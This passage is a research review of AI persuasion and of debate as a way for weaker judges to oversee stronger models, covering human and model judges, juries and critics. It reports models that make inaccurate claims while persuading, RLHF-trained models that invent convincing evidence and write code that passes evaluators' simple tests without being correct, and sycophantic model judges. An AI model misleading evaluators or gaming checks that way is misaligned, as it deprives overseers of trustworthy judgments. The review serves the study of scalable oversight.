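The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement with a policy position on a 100-point scale and compared it with that of people who had no persuasive conversation. They also used a model to fact-check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

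Telling a model to supply facts and evidence persuaded people more than telling it to use moral appeals or stories. This instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

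The researchers also trained a scorer to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most, then used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn (best-of-*N* sampling). In open-weight models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%.

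More persuasive chatbots were therefore often less accurate, but inaccuracy does not seem to have made them persuasive. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Stronger evidence comes from comparing conditions with the same total number of claims. Those with more inaccurate claims were not detectably more persuasive.

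This may seem inconsistent with the conspiracy experiments, where banning falsehoods made such a difference. A likely explanation is that most policy disputes offer both sides plenty of true facts, so a speaker can persuade without making things up, while someone defending a false conspiracy theory has fewer true facts to use.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with expert persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy, with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 less than AI, and the canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, 5.9 less than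 AI. When the researchers limited AI to messages of human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners were very poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt the speaker had lied or made things up.

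The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), considers this good news for human reasonableness. He argues that if persuasion requires evidence, reality limits what people can be persuaded of. This is reassuring only if listeners can tell real evidence from invented evidence, and in these conversations they mostly could not.

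In a debate, an opponent could check claims for the judges. Equal word limits would also stop one side from winning just by writing more. But an honest debater still could not answer dozens of claims one by one within that limit, and would have to choose the ones the dishonest case depends on.

### Training a model to win approval

In the experiments described so far, researchers told the model which side to take. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, let the model choose its own answer and never told it to mislead anyone. They trained one small model to answer QuALITY questions with a supporting argument and another to write programs. The training rewards imitated human judgments. For QuALITY, one reward came from the verdicts of Khan and colleagues' human judges and another from the general preferences of chatbot users. For programs, the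 reward depended on passing two simple tests, because people checking code in a pilot had mostly relied on a few such tests.

The researchers then hired 35 freelancers to judge the QuALITY answers and 10 students to judge the programs, with 250 problems for each task. The freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program.

| Source of the training reward | Change in share of outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
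|---|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts on QuALITY arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple tests per program | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. The model trained to answer questions invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended wrong answers. The model trained to program wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

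Roger's case for open consultancy relied on the idea that training an adviser to be convincing would lead it to choose the right answer. Here, this training improved the arguments but not the choice of answer. Training on correctness did improve the models' answers, and their remaining errors misled people far less often, so the models' limited ability does not fully explain the result. The time limit may have mattered more. Evaluators had three minutes, which is much too short to read a QuALITY passage, so they had to rely heavily on the argument.

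### AI models as legal judges

Developers would probably use models as judges for much of debate training. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested 20 judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales on which the real judges had disagreed. In one test, the model decided a case from the facts alone and then, in a new conversation, saw the same facts with an argument for the other side. In the main experiment, it read arguments for both sides, written by models of differing skill. Four of the judges show how much the results varied:

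| Judge | Changed its decision after one opposing argument | Average win rate of the stronger of two advocates | Changed its decision when the two sides swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 11% | 60% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 61% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 93% | 70% | 26% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 59% | 58% |

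A judge that skilled advocates cannot sway may still be unreliable. With two advocates, GPT-5-nano looked as independent as the much larger models, but a single argument usually changed its decision, and so did swapping the order of the two sides. Suttle and Lillis infer that it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones and was deciding partly at random.

How a lone argument was presented also affected the judge's decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when it saw the argument in a new conversation, but in 55% when a user presented the argument in reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. With two advocates, there is no single user to agree with, so adding a second speaker can help a model judge even if that speaker says nothing useful.

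Legal content had some influence too. The researchers gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case and matched them against copies of the same model that had no summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by small margins. Since the real judges had disagreed, the study cannot show whether better advocacy led to better decisions.

### The missing opponent

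None of these studies tests two equally able speakers on a question with a known answer. Suttle and Lillis included opposing advocates but deliberately made them unequal and chose cases without an agreed solution. In the other studies, the listener heard one speaker at a time.

The political studies also cannot show whether persuasion leads people to wrong conclusions. Fact-checkers can identify false claims in the arguments, such as a wrong immigration figure, but they cannot mark a person's support for lower immigration as an error. A chatbot that moves opinion by 12 points may therefore have misled people or informed them.

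Almost nobody in these experiments had the chance to refute anything, so the results do not contradict Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But they do make it risky to assume that the truth will persuade an uncertain listener without help. In debate, that help has to come from the opponent or from evidence the judge can verify. The opponent may not help much, since rebuttals added little in Arnesen and colleagues' self-play experiment.

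## Judges who start with a false belief

In most hidden-passage experiments, judges know nothing about the story, so they start near even odds. Judges of real questions often already have an opinion, and one of the debaters will argue for it. If that opinion is wrong, the honest debater has the harder job, because they have to change the judge's mind. Two studies recorded judges' answers both before and after the debate, so their results show how often debate corrects a wrong answer and how often it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

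### COVID-19 claims before mainstream and sceptical judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

The judges assessed 121 claims from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that home-sewn cloth masks stop fewer airborne germs than surgical masks do. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite web pages from a collection that included reliable sources and misinformation. Judges could ask questions over three rounds but could not open the sources. Before and after each session, they said whether they thought the claim was true and how confident they were.

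| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant for mainstream judges but not for sceptics (*p* = 0.2). Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, though that difference between the groups may be due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

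The sceptics were also nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges at the start, so doubting vaccines evidently did not make people much worse at judging specific claims about droplets or antibodies. Comparing the two groups is therefore not very useful for studying judges who are wrong on the question under debate. Sorting the sessions by the judge's first answer is more useful.

Among mainstream judges, debate and consultancy corrected wrong answers equally often, in about 15.5% of sessions each. Debate's whole advantage in this group came from turning fewer right answers into wrong ones, which happened in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

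The pattern was similar among judges in either group who were at least 70% confident at the start. After debate, 13% of their right answers became wrong, compared with 27% after consultancy. Of their wrong answers, 33% became right after debate and 42% after consultancy, though that difference could easily be chance. Confident judges with a false belief were thus no more likely to give it up after hearing both sides than after hearing one consultant, who argued for the truth only half the time.

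Debate did improve calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, so after hearing a consultant they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

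However, the comparison with consultancy is flawed because the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them back for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Before the debates, these 51 were only about two points more accurate than the full group had been before consultancy, so they did not know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at using arguments. This selection does not affect the 7-point rise within the debate sessions.

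People also judged claims about climate change. Across the two subjects, Rahman and colleagues put debate's lead over consultancy at 4 to 10 points.

### Models that imitate the human judges

The researchers repeated the COVID-19 experiment with model judges. They gave GPT-4o a human judge's profile, including age, politics, religion and answers to 13 questions about the virus, and told it to judge as that person. In some debates the debaters knew the profile and could adapt their arguments to it.

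| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a profile the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a profile the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no profile | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no profile | 69.8% |

Rahman and colleagues suggest that judges with such personas could help supervise advanced AI systems. But the personas did not make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with the human judges' verdicts on 66.1% of debates when it had a persona and 67.9% when it didn't. Two judges who are right 78% and 70% of the time would agree on about 61% of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated, so GPT-4o with a persona shared few of the human judges' errors.

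Giving GPT-4o a persona raised its accuracy on these claims to 78.5%, for reasons that remain unclear. This result does not show that debate can correct a biased person or that a weak judge can supervise a stronger model, because GPT-4o was both judge and debater.

### People judging unfamiliar science

Several of the researchers behind the 2025 study of debaters' own beliefs also ran the other experiment, published in October 2026 as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supercomputers that can do a billion billion calculations per second. For each one, they wrote a true and a false general view and ten related pairs of specific statements.

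For example, someone who holds the false general view that nobody has built reliable supersonic aircraft is likely to accept the false statement that in the 1970s the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight. The true statement is that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn and no hidden text to quote. Each debater had to argue in line with the general view behind its statement, so that the two would not drift towards the same position. The five experiments had 507 participants, who each saw only one debate or consultancy. About half began with the false general view of their topic.

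| People's general view at the start | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| False | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The overall improvement with debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). Debate moved 20.7% of people from the wrong answer to the right one and 4.4% the other way. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, yet it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did.

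As with the mainstream judges of COVID-19 claims, debate's advantage over consultancy came almost entirely from keeping people from abandoning right answers. Consultancy moved nearly as many people to the right answer as debate did (20.0%), but it moved 22.5% to the wrong one. The people whom debate corrected probably weren't very attached to their first answers. The researchers chose topics on which opinions are weak, and average confidence before the debate was only 58. The result shows that debate can correct a mistaken guess, which is easier than changing a firm conviction.

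An accuracy of 57.6%, or 53 people out of 92, is also modest when there are only two options. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so this group alone does not show that people did better than chance after the debate. The group had also started unusually low. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. That final figure is clearly above chance, but the gain is 10 points, compared with 16 in the first group.

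Among judges who began with the false general view, accuracy more than doubled, but the dishonest debater still won 56% of the time. If a developer's judges mostly shared a misconception, training on their verdicts would reward debaters for defending it.

A developer could reduce this problem by discarding uncertain verdicts. When the researchers kept only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. Raising the threshold to 85% added one more percentage point and kept 28% of the verdicts.

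It is less clear whether debate changed people's wider views. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% after it, which is not significantly better than chance.

The answer key may have made some of these results less clear. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, using specialist sources for the true ones, but no subject experts checked them. For example, they count as true the general view that 3D printing has enabled people to make human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ.

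### Giving a model a false belief

The researchers then showed the debates to weaker models. Most of these already knew the answers, so the researchers also ran versions in which they assigned each judge a belief. They told half the judges to hold the true general view and half to hold the false one. They instructed each judge to answer from that perspective, but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons.

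| Judge | No planted belief | Planted beliefs, half true and half false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Without a planted belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, but the drop just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). Three small open models also became less accurate. Gemma-3-4B fell the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why models that already knew most of the answers gained so little.

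The averages for judges with planted beliefs hide opposite changes in those given the true view and those given the false one. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 judges further towards the view they had been given. Those with the true view went from 91.4% to 93.4%, and those with the false view from 13.1% to 8.1%. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but the same thing happened more strongly when the researchers asked about a different statement on the same topic. Consultancy had the opposite effect. Judges with the true view fell from 92% to 75%, and those with the false view rose from 11% to 21%, apparently because both groups tended to defer to whoever was speaking.

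The judges that changed their answers suggest why debate had this effect. Of the 198 Claude judges with the false view, 26 initially chose the true statement, and 23 of those switched to the false one after the debate. Each debater tied its statement to a general view, as instructed, so a judge that had misread which statement matched its assigned view could discover the mistake from the debate. On this reading, the debate helped the judge follow its instructions rather than persuading it of a falsehood.

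This makes a planted belief a poor substitute for a human one. A person who wrongly believes that supersonic airliners never existed hasn't been instructed to keep believing it. Claude Sonnet 4 probably knew about Concorde and was answering as someone who didn't. People with the false view gained 24 points from debate, while Claude judges with the false view lost 5. The researchers acknowledge that some judges may have found it contradictory to maintain a perspective while being ready to abandon it.

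The researchers tried to plant beliefs more deeply in the small open models by altering the models' internal activity. They first compared a model's activity when it played characters, such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying, with its activity as an ordinary assistant. Then, while the model judged, they kept its activity close to the pattern for one of these characters. This method alone produced the intended answer 58% of the time, compared with 76% for a written instruction. Debate did not significantly improve accuracy with any method.

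Not every model moved further towards its planted belief. Among judges with the false view, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. How judges respond to debate evidently depends on the model, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

### Why the two studies disagree about model judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about model judges than Rahman and colleagues did, but the two studies measured different things. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and models with people, while the other study compared each judge with its own earlier answer, which is a harder test for debate. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate only sometimes made Qwen2.5-7B more accurate than it was without help.

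The studies also differed in how they gave models a viewpoint. In the earlier one, a profile that included distrust of vaccines did not settle a question such as whether talking releases droplets that hang in the air, so GPT-4o could still use what it knew. In the later one, the planted view nearly determined the answer, and models gave the matching answer 87% of the time before the debate. Because half the judges were given each view, average accuracy was bound to start near 50%. The final scores of 51% to 61% therefore do not show that these models judge no better than people.

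GPT-4o was tested in both studies, and its results are compatible. In the COVID-19 experiment, it was more accurate after debate than after consultancy. In the later study, it gained 7 points from debate when it had a planted belief. The finding that debate did no better than consultancy comes from Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that the later study tested with both methods.

### Juries of people

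All the experiments so far took verdicts from one judge at a time. Some theorists have proposed juries as a defence against judge hacking, since a trick that works on one judge may fail on another. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested several kinds of jury.

The best results came from voting. The researchers sorted people who had judged the same debate separately into 72 groups of three, instead of assembling real juries. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains after debate were statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but weighting added only two correct groups out of 72.

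Most of the gain came from the debate, since it is measured from the same groups' votes beforehand. The vote itself added about as much as arithmetic would predict. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 58.6%, the pooled accuracy of people after a debate, this gives 62.8%.

The same formula shows that a majority vote does worse than the individual judges when each is right less than half the time, as can happen when most of them share a misconception. People with the false general view were right 44.4% of the time after debate, and the majority of three such people voting independently would be right 41.6% of the time. In the groups where most members began with the false view, the majority was right in 41.7% of cases after the debate, up from 19.4% before it. In the other groups, the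 majority was right in 83.3% of cases after the debate.

After discussion, people were more confident but not significantly more accurate. In one experiment, groups of two to four read a debate and then talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person chatted with two models, one arguing for each statement, without knowing what they were talking to. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, not a significant change, and confidence rose from 71 to 76. A developer who uses confidence to decide which verdicts to keep should therefore record it before judges talk to one another.

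### Panels of models and the pull of the majority

The researchers also formed panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with planted beliefs. The majority was always as narrow as possible, and it held the true view in half the panels and the false view in the other half. Panels of three ended with these results:

| How the panel decided | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote weighted by confidence | 55.3% |
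| Simple vote | 53.8% |
| Discussion, then individual answers | 50.0% |
| Discussion until they agreed | 44.0% |

Neither kind of voting was significantly more accurate than the panel's answers before the debate, and panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Making the judges agree clearly reduced accuracy in panels where most judges held the true view, from 92.6% to 81.9%.

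Judges in identical panels tended to give in to the majority. In panels of three that did not have to agree, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

Discussion worked better in mixed panels, which combined five models and gave each judge a made-up demographic identity. It raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven identical judges. The experiment cannot show whether the mix of models or the identities were responsible. It also did not test voting in mixed panels, so it is unknown whether these judges needed discussion.

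Being outnumbered did not affect true and false views equally. These are the shares of minority judges who changed their answer:

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the true answer | Minority judges who gave up the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The researchers suggest that false positions may be more persuasive than true ones when judges are otherwise alike, which would count against Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also suggest that judges given the false view may instead hold on to it more firmly.

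Other results from the same study make the first explanation doubtful. The truth did better in the mixed panels, which discussed the same statements. Claude Sonnet 4 also switched about equally often in either direction when it heard a single consultant. Of the judges with the true view who began with the right answer, 22% switched to the wrong one. Of those with the false view who began with the wrong answer, 20% switched to the right one.

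The second explanation fits the mixed panels better, because some of the models in them held the planted false view less firmly. But in identical panels, judges with the false view do not seem to have been more convinced of it than judges with the true view were of theirs. When they were in the minority, they reported slightly less confidence than judges with the true view (78.7 compared with 81.5). Before the debate, Claude judges given the false view also chose the statement that matched it a little less often than those given the true view (87% compared with 91%).

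However, a model can keep to an assigned role without being confident in it. A judge told to hold a false view may reject the facts against it because its character would, while a judge with the true view has no role to protect and can take the other side's arguments at face value. This would explain why false views survived better in identical panels, without implying that falsehood is more persuasive in general. This is only a conjecture, and the difference it explains is uncertain because it was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for confidence (*p* = 0.22). Panels whose members disagreed without being assigned a belief would be a better test, because no judge would have a role to keep up.

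## Weaker models judging stronger ones when nothing is hidden

In a hidden-passage debate, the judge can improve just by learning what the story says. Future supervisors may instead see a whole proof or program and still be unable to tell whether it is right. Researchers can imitate this by using a weaker model as the judge and showing it everything the debaters see, so that its only disadvantage is ability.

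Debate faces a harder test when the judge already has all the evidence, because debaters can no longer help by quoting it. They have to point out something the judge missed, and the judge has to be able to follow the point. The judge also has a real chance of answering correctly alone, so a confusing debate can make its answers worse. Khan and colleagues got poor results on standard benchmarks, but their judge was the same model as the debaters, so those experiments did not test whether debate helps a weaker judge.

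### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. They turned nine datasets into two-option questions and sampled 128 questions from each. Three came with an article the judge could not see. Five had nothing hidden and covered college exams, graduate-level science, grade-school mathematics, formal logic and common misconceptions. The ninth combined college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

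Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. Debates lasted three rounds, with best-of-4 sampling for each turn. Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task, but the more demanding comparison is with the same judge answering alone:

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, article hidden | Debate compared with no help, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
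| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images, and debate made no significant difference there (*p* = 0.11).

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. Of the two remaining judges, one showed a small gain from debate and the other a null result. With so many comparisons, a single *p*-value of 0.037 is weak evidence that debate helps.

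The researchers suspect that the judges' training put debate at a disadvantage. Developers train and test models mainly on answering questions directly, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task. If so, some training in judging debates might produce a clear gain, but the researchers did not test this.

They also read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were logic puzzles, and the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use it. The other twelve came from the questions about misconceptions. Half of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer. In two more, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. In the logic puzzles,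 the failures were mostly the judge's rather than the debaters', whereas Khan and colleagues had found that the debaters limited accuracy when a story was hidden.

Changes to the format had little effect on judges' accuracy, which was about the same after one round as after three, and with or without best-of-4 sampling. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering either had no effect or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this prompted weak judges to rely on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

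The link between debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy was also weaker than in Khan and colleagues' study. Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4 sampling. Every debater was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate when an article was hidden from it. When nothing was hidden, the truthful side's advantage did not clearly grow with skill, and the judge's accuracy varied little between debaters. The judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which needed little help with questions it could see in full, but results with the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro were broadly similar.

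### Letting one side choose its answer

In those debates, Kenton and colleagues assigned each debater an answer. They also examined open consultancy, which Roger proposed in *Open consultancy*, and a matching format they called open debate. In open debate, one debater defends the answer its model gives when asked the question directly, and an opponent defends the other answer. To study this format, they reused the existing debates and marked which debater had the answer the model would have chosen.

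Judges were about as likely to believe an open consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were somewhat less likely to accept a correct answer but much more likely to reject a wrong one.

Overall accuracy can hide the value of this. Suppose the model chooses the right answer on 84% of questions. A judge who always agrees with it will be right 84% of the time. A judge who accepts 85% of the right choices and 50% of the wrong ones will be right only 79% of the time. Yet the second judge would be more useful for training, because it would reward right answers more often than wrong ones. In Kenton and colleagues' results, weaker judges were less accurate overall with open debate than with open consultancy.

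Still, the wrong answers in this test were ones the model had given when asked directly. The results suggest that an opponent can stop a weak judge from reinforcing a model's honest mistakes, but they do not show how judges would respond to a model that knowingly argued for a wrong answer.

### Adding a critic that may agree

Ethan Elasky and Frank Nakasako, of Palaestra Research, moved from two-option questions to problems where the model has to produce a solution. In their early experiments on programming tasks and abstract puzzles, reported in February 2026, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. Judges who saw only the proposed solutions usually did at least as well as those who read a debate.

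The worst failures came when both debaters had written faulty programs. GPT-5-nano, judging GPT-5-mini, gave the right verdict in 11% of these cases after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako thought the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right.

The researchers later attributed much of this to flaws in the programming benchmark. A review of its 1,140 tasks found problems in 646. One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the test's expected answer was nine. Careful debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge approved them, but these approvals were scored as mistakes because they disagreed with the answer key.

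*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which the two published with Naman Goyal in May 2026, used problems with more reliable answers. These were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, a collection of competition problems with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the model has to infer a rule from examples and produce exactly the right grid.

A debate in this study works as follows:

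1. The proposer writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it, decides whether it is correct, and explains why. It is free to agree.
3. Both then write two rounds of speeches, without seeing what the other is writing in the same round.
4. The judge decides whether the solution is correct.

The comparison condition is a form of open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution with no critic. The researchers also tested both formats without the later speeches, so the judge saw either the solution alone or the solution with the critic's first assessment.

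### Why the study does not use accuracy

When most solutions are correct, a judge can score well on accuracy by approving everything. The researchers therefore used macro-F1. Consider two judges who each assess 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct:

| | Approved by judge A | Rejected by judge A | Approved by judge B | Rejected by judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 correct solutions | 70 | 0 | 55 | 15 |
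| 30 wrong solutions | 30 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Both judges are right 70% of the time, but judge A's verdicts carry no information. The F1 score measures how well a judge identifies one class of solution:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

For correct solutions, judge A has 70 hits, 30 false alarms and no misses, so its F1 score is 0.82. For wrong solutions it has no hits, so it scores 0. Judge B scores 0.79 for correct solutions and 0.50 for wrong ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, which is 0.41 for judge A and 0.64 for judge B.

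The researchers tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge from the same developer. The Qwen and gpt-oss names include each model's size in billions of parameters.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Macro-F1 gain from debate over consultancy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
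| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped three of the judges and had no detectable effect on the other two, although the study could have missed gains of less than about 3 to 5 percentage points. Those three judges approved 7 to 10 points fewer of the wrong solutions after debate than after consultancy, and rejected about as many correct ones. This is useful for training because approving a wrong solution rewards a model for a mistake.

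Adding a second consultant did not help the judge the way adding a critic did. When two copies of the larger Qwen debater each independently wrote and defended a solution, the judge did not do significantly better than with one consultant. With two copies of the smaller Qwen debater, the judge did worse.

### When a critic helps

The researchers propose that debate helps when the critic provides a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge to check the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

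All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone but assessed 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. That was not enough for a pair to succeed, and the successful pairs differed from the others in how well the critic classified solutions compared with the unaided judge. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better, so neither judge had much to gain from the critic.

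To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers reviewed a selection of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem on its own. After full debates, the successful judges had done so in 91% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and the small Qwen judge's share fell from 67% to 53%. When there was a critic, these two judges tended to summarise its view.

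The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Both parts of the condition held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so these pairs cannot show whether each part is necessary.

A further test gives better evidence that the gap between critic and judge matters. The researchers kept the larger Qwen pair's debates unchanged but replaced the judge with a copy of the stronger model. They also tried a simpler prompt, because the original one told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and construct a check of their own. Macro-F1 changed as follows:

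| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Consultancy scores rose with a stronger judge or a simpler prompt while debate scores barely changed, so the critic added less when the judge was better on its own. About half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that had made the judge worse at consultancy. The researchers therefore treat 7.3 points as the more reliable figure for this pair. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with a simpler prompt, so those gains could be inflated too.

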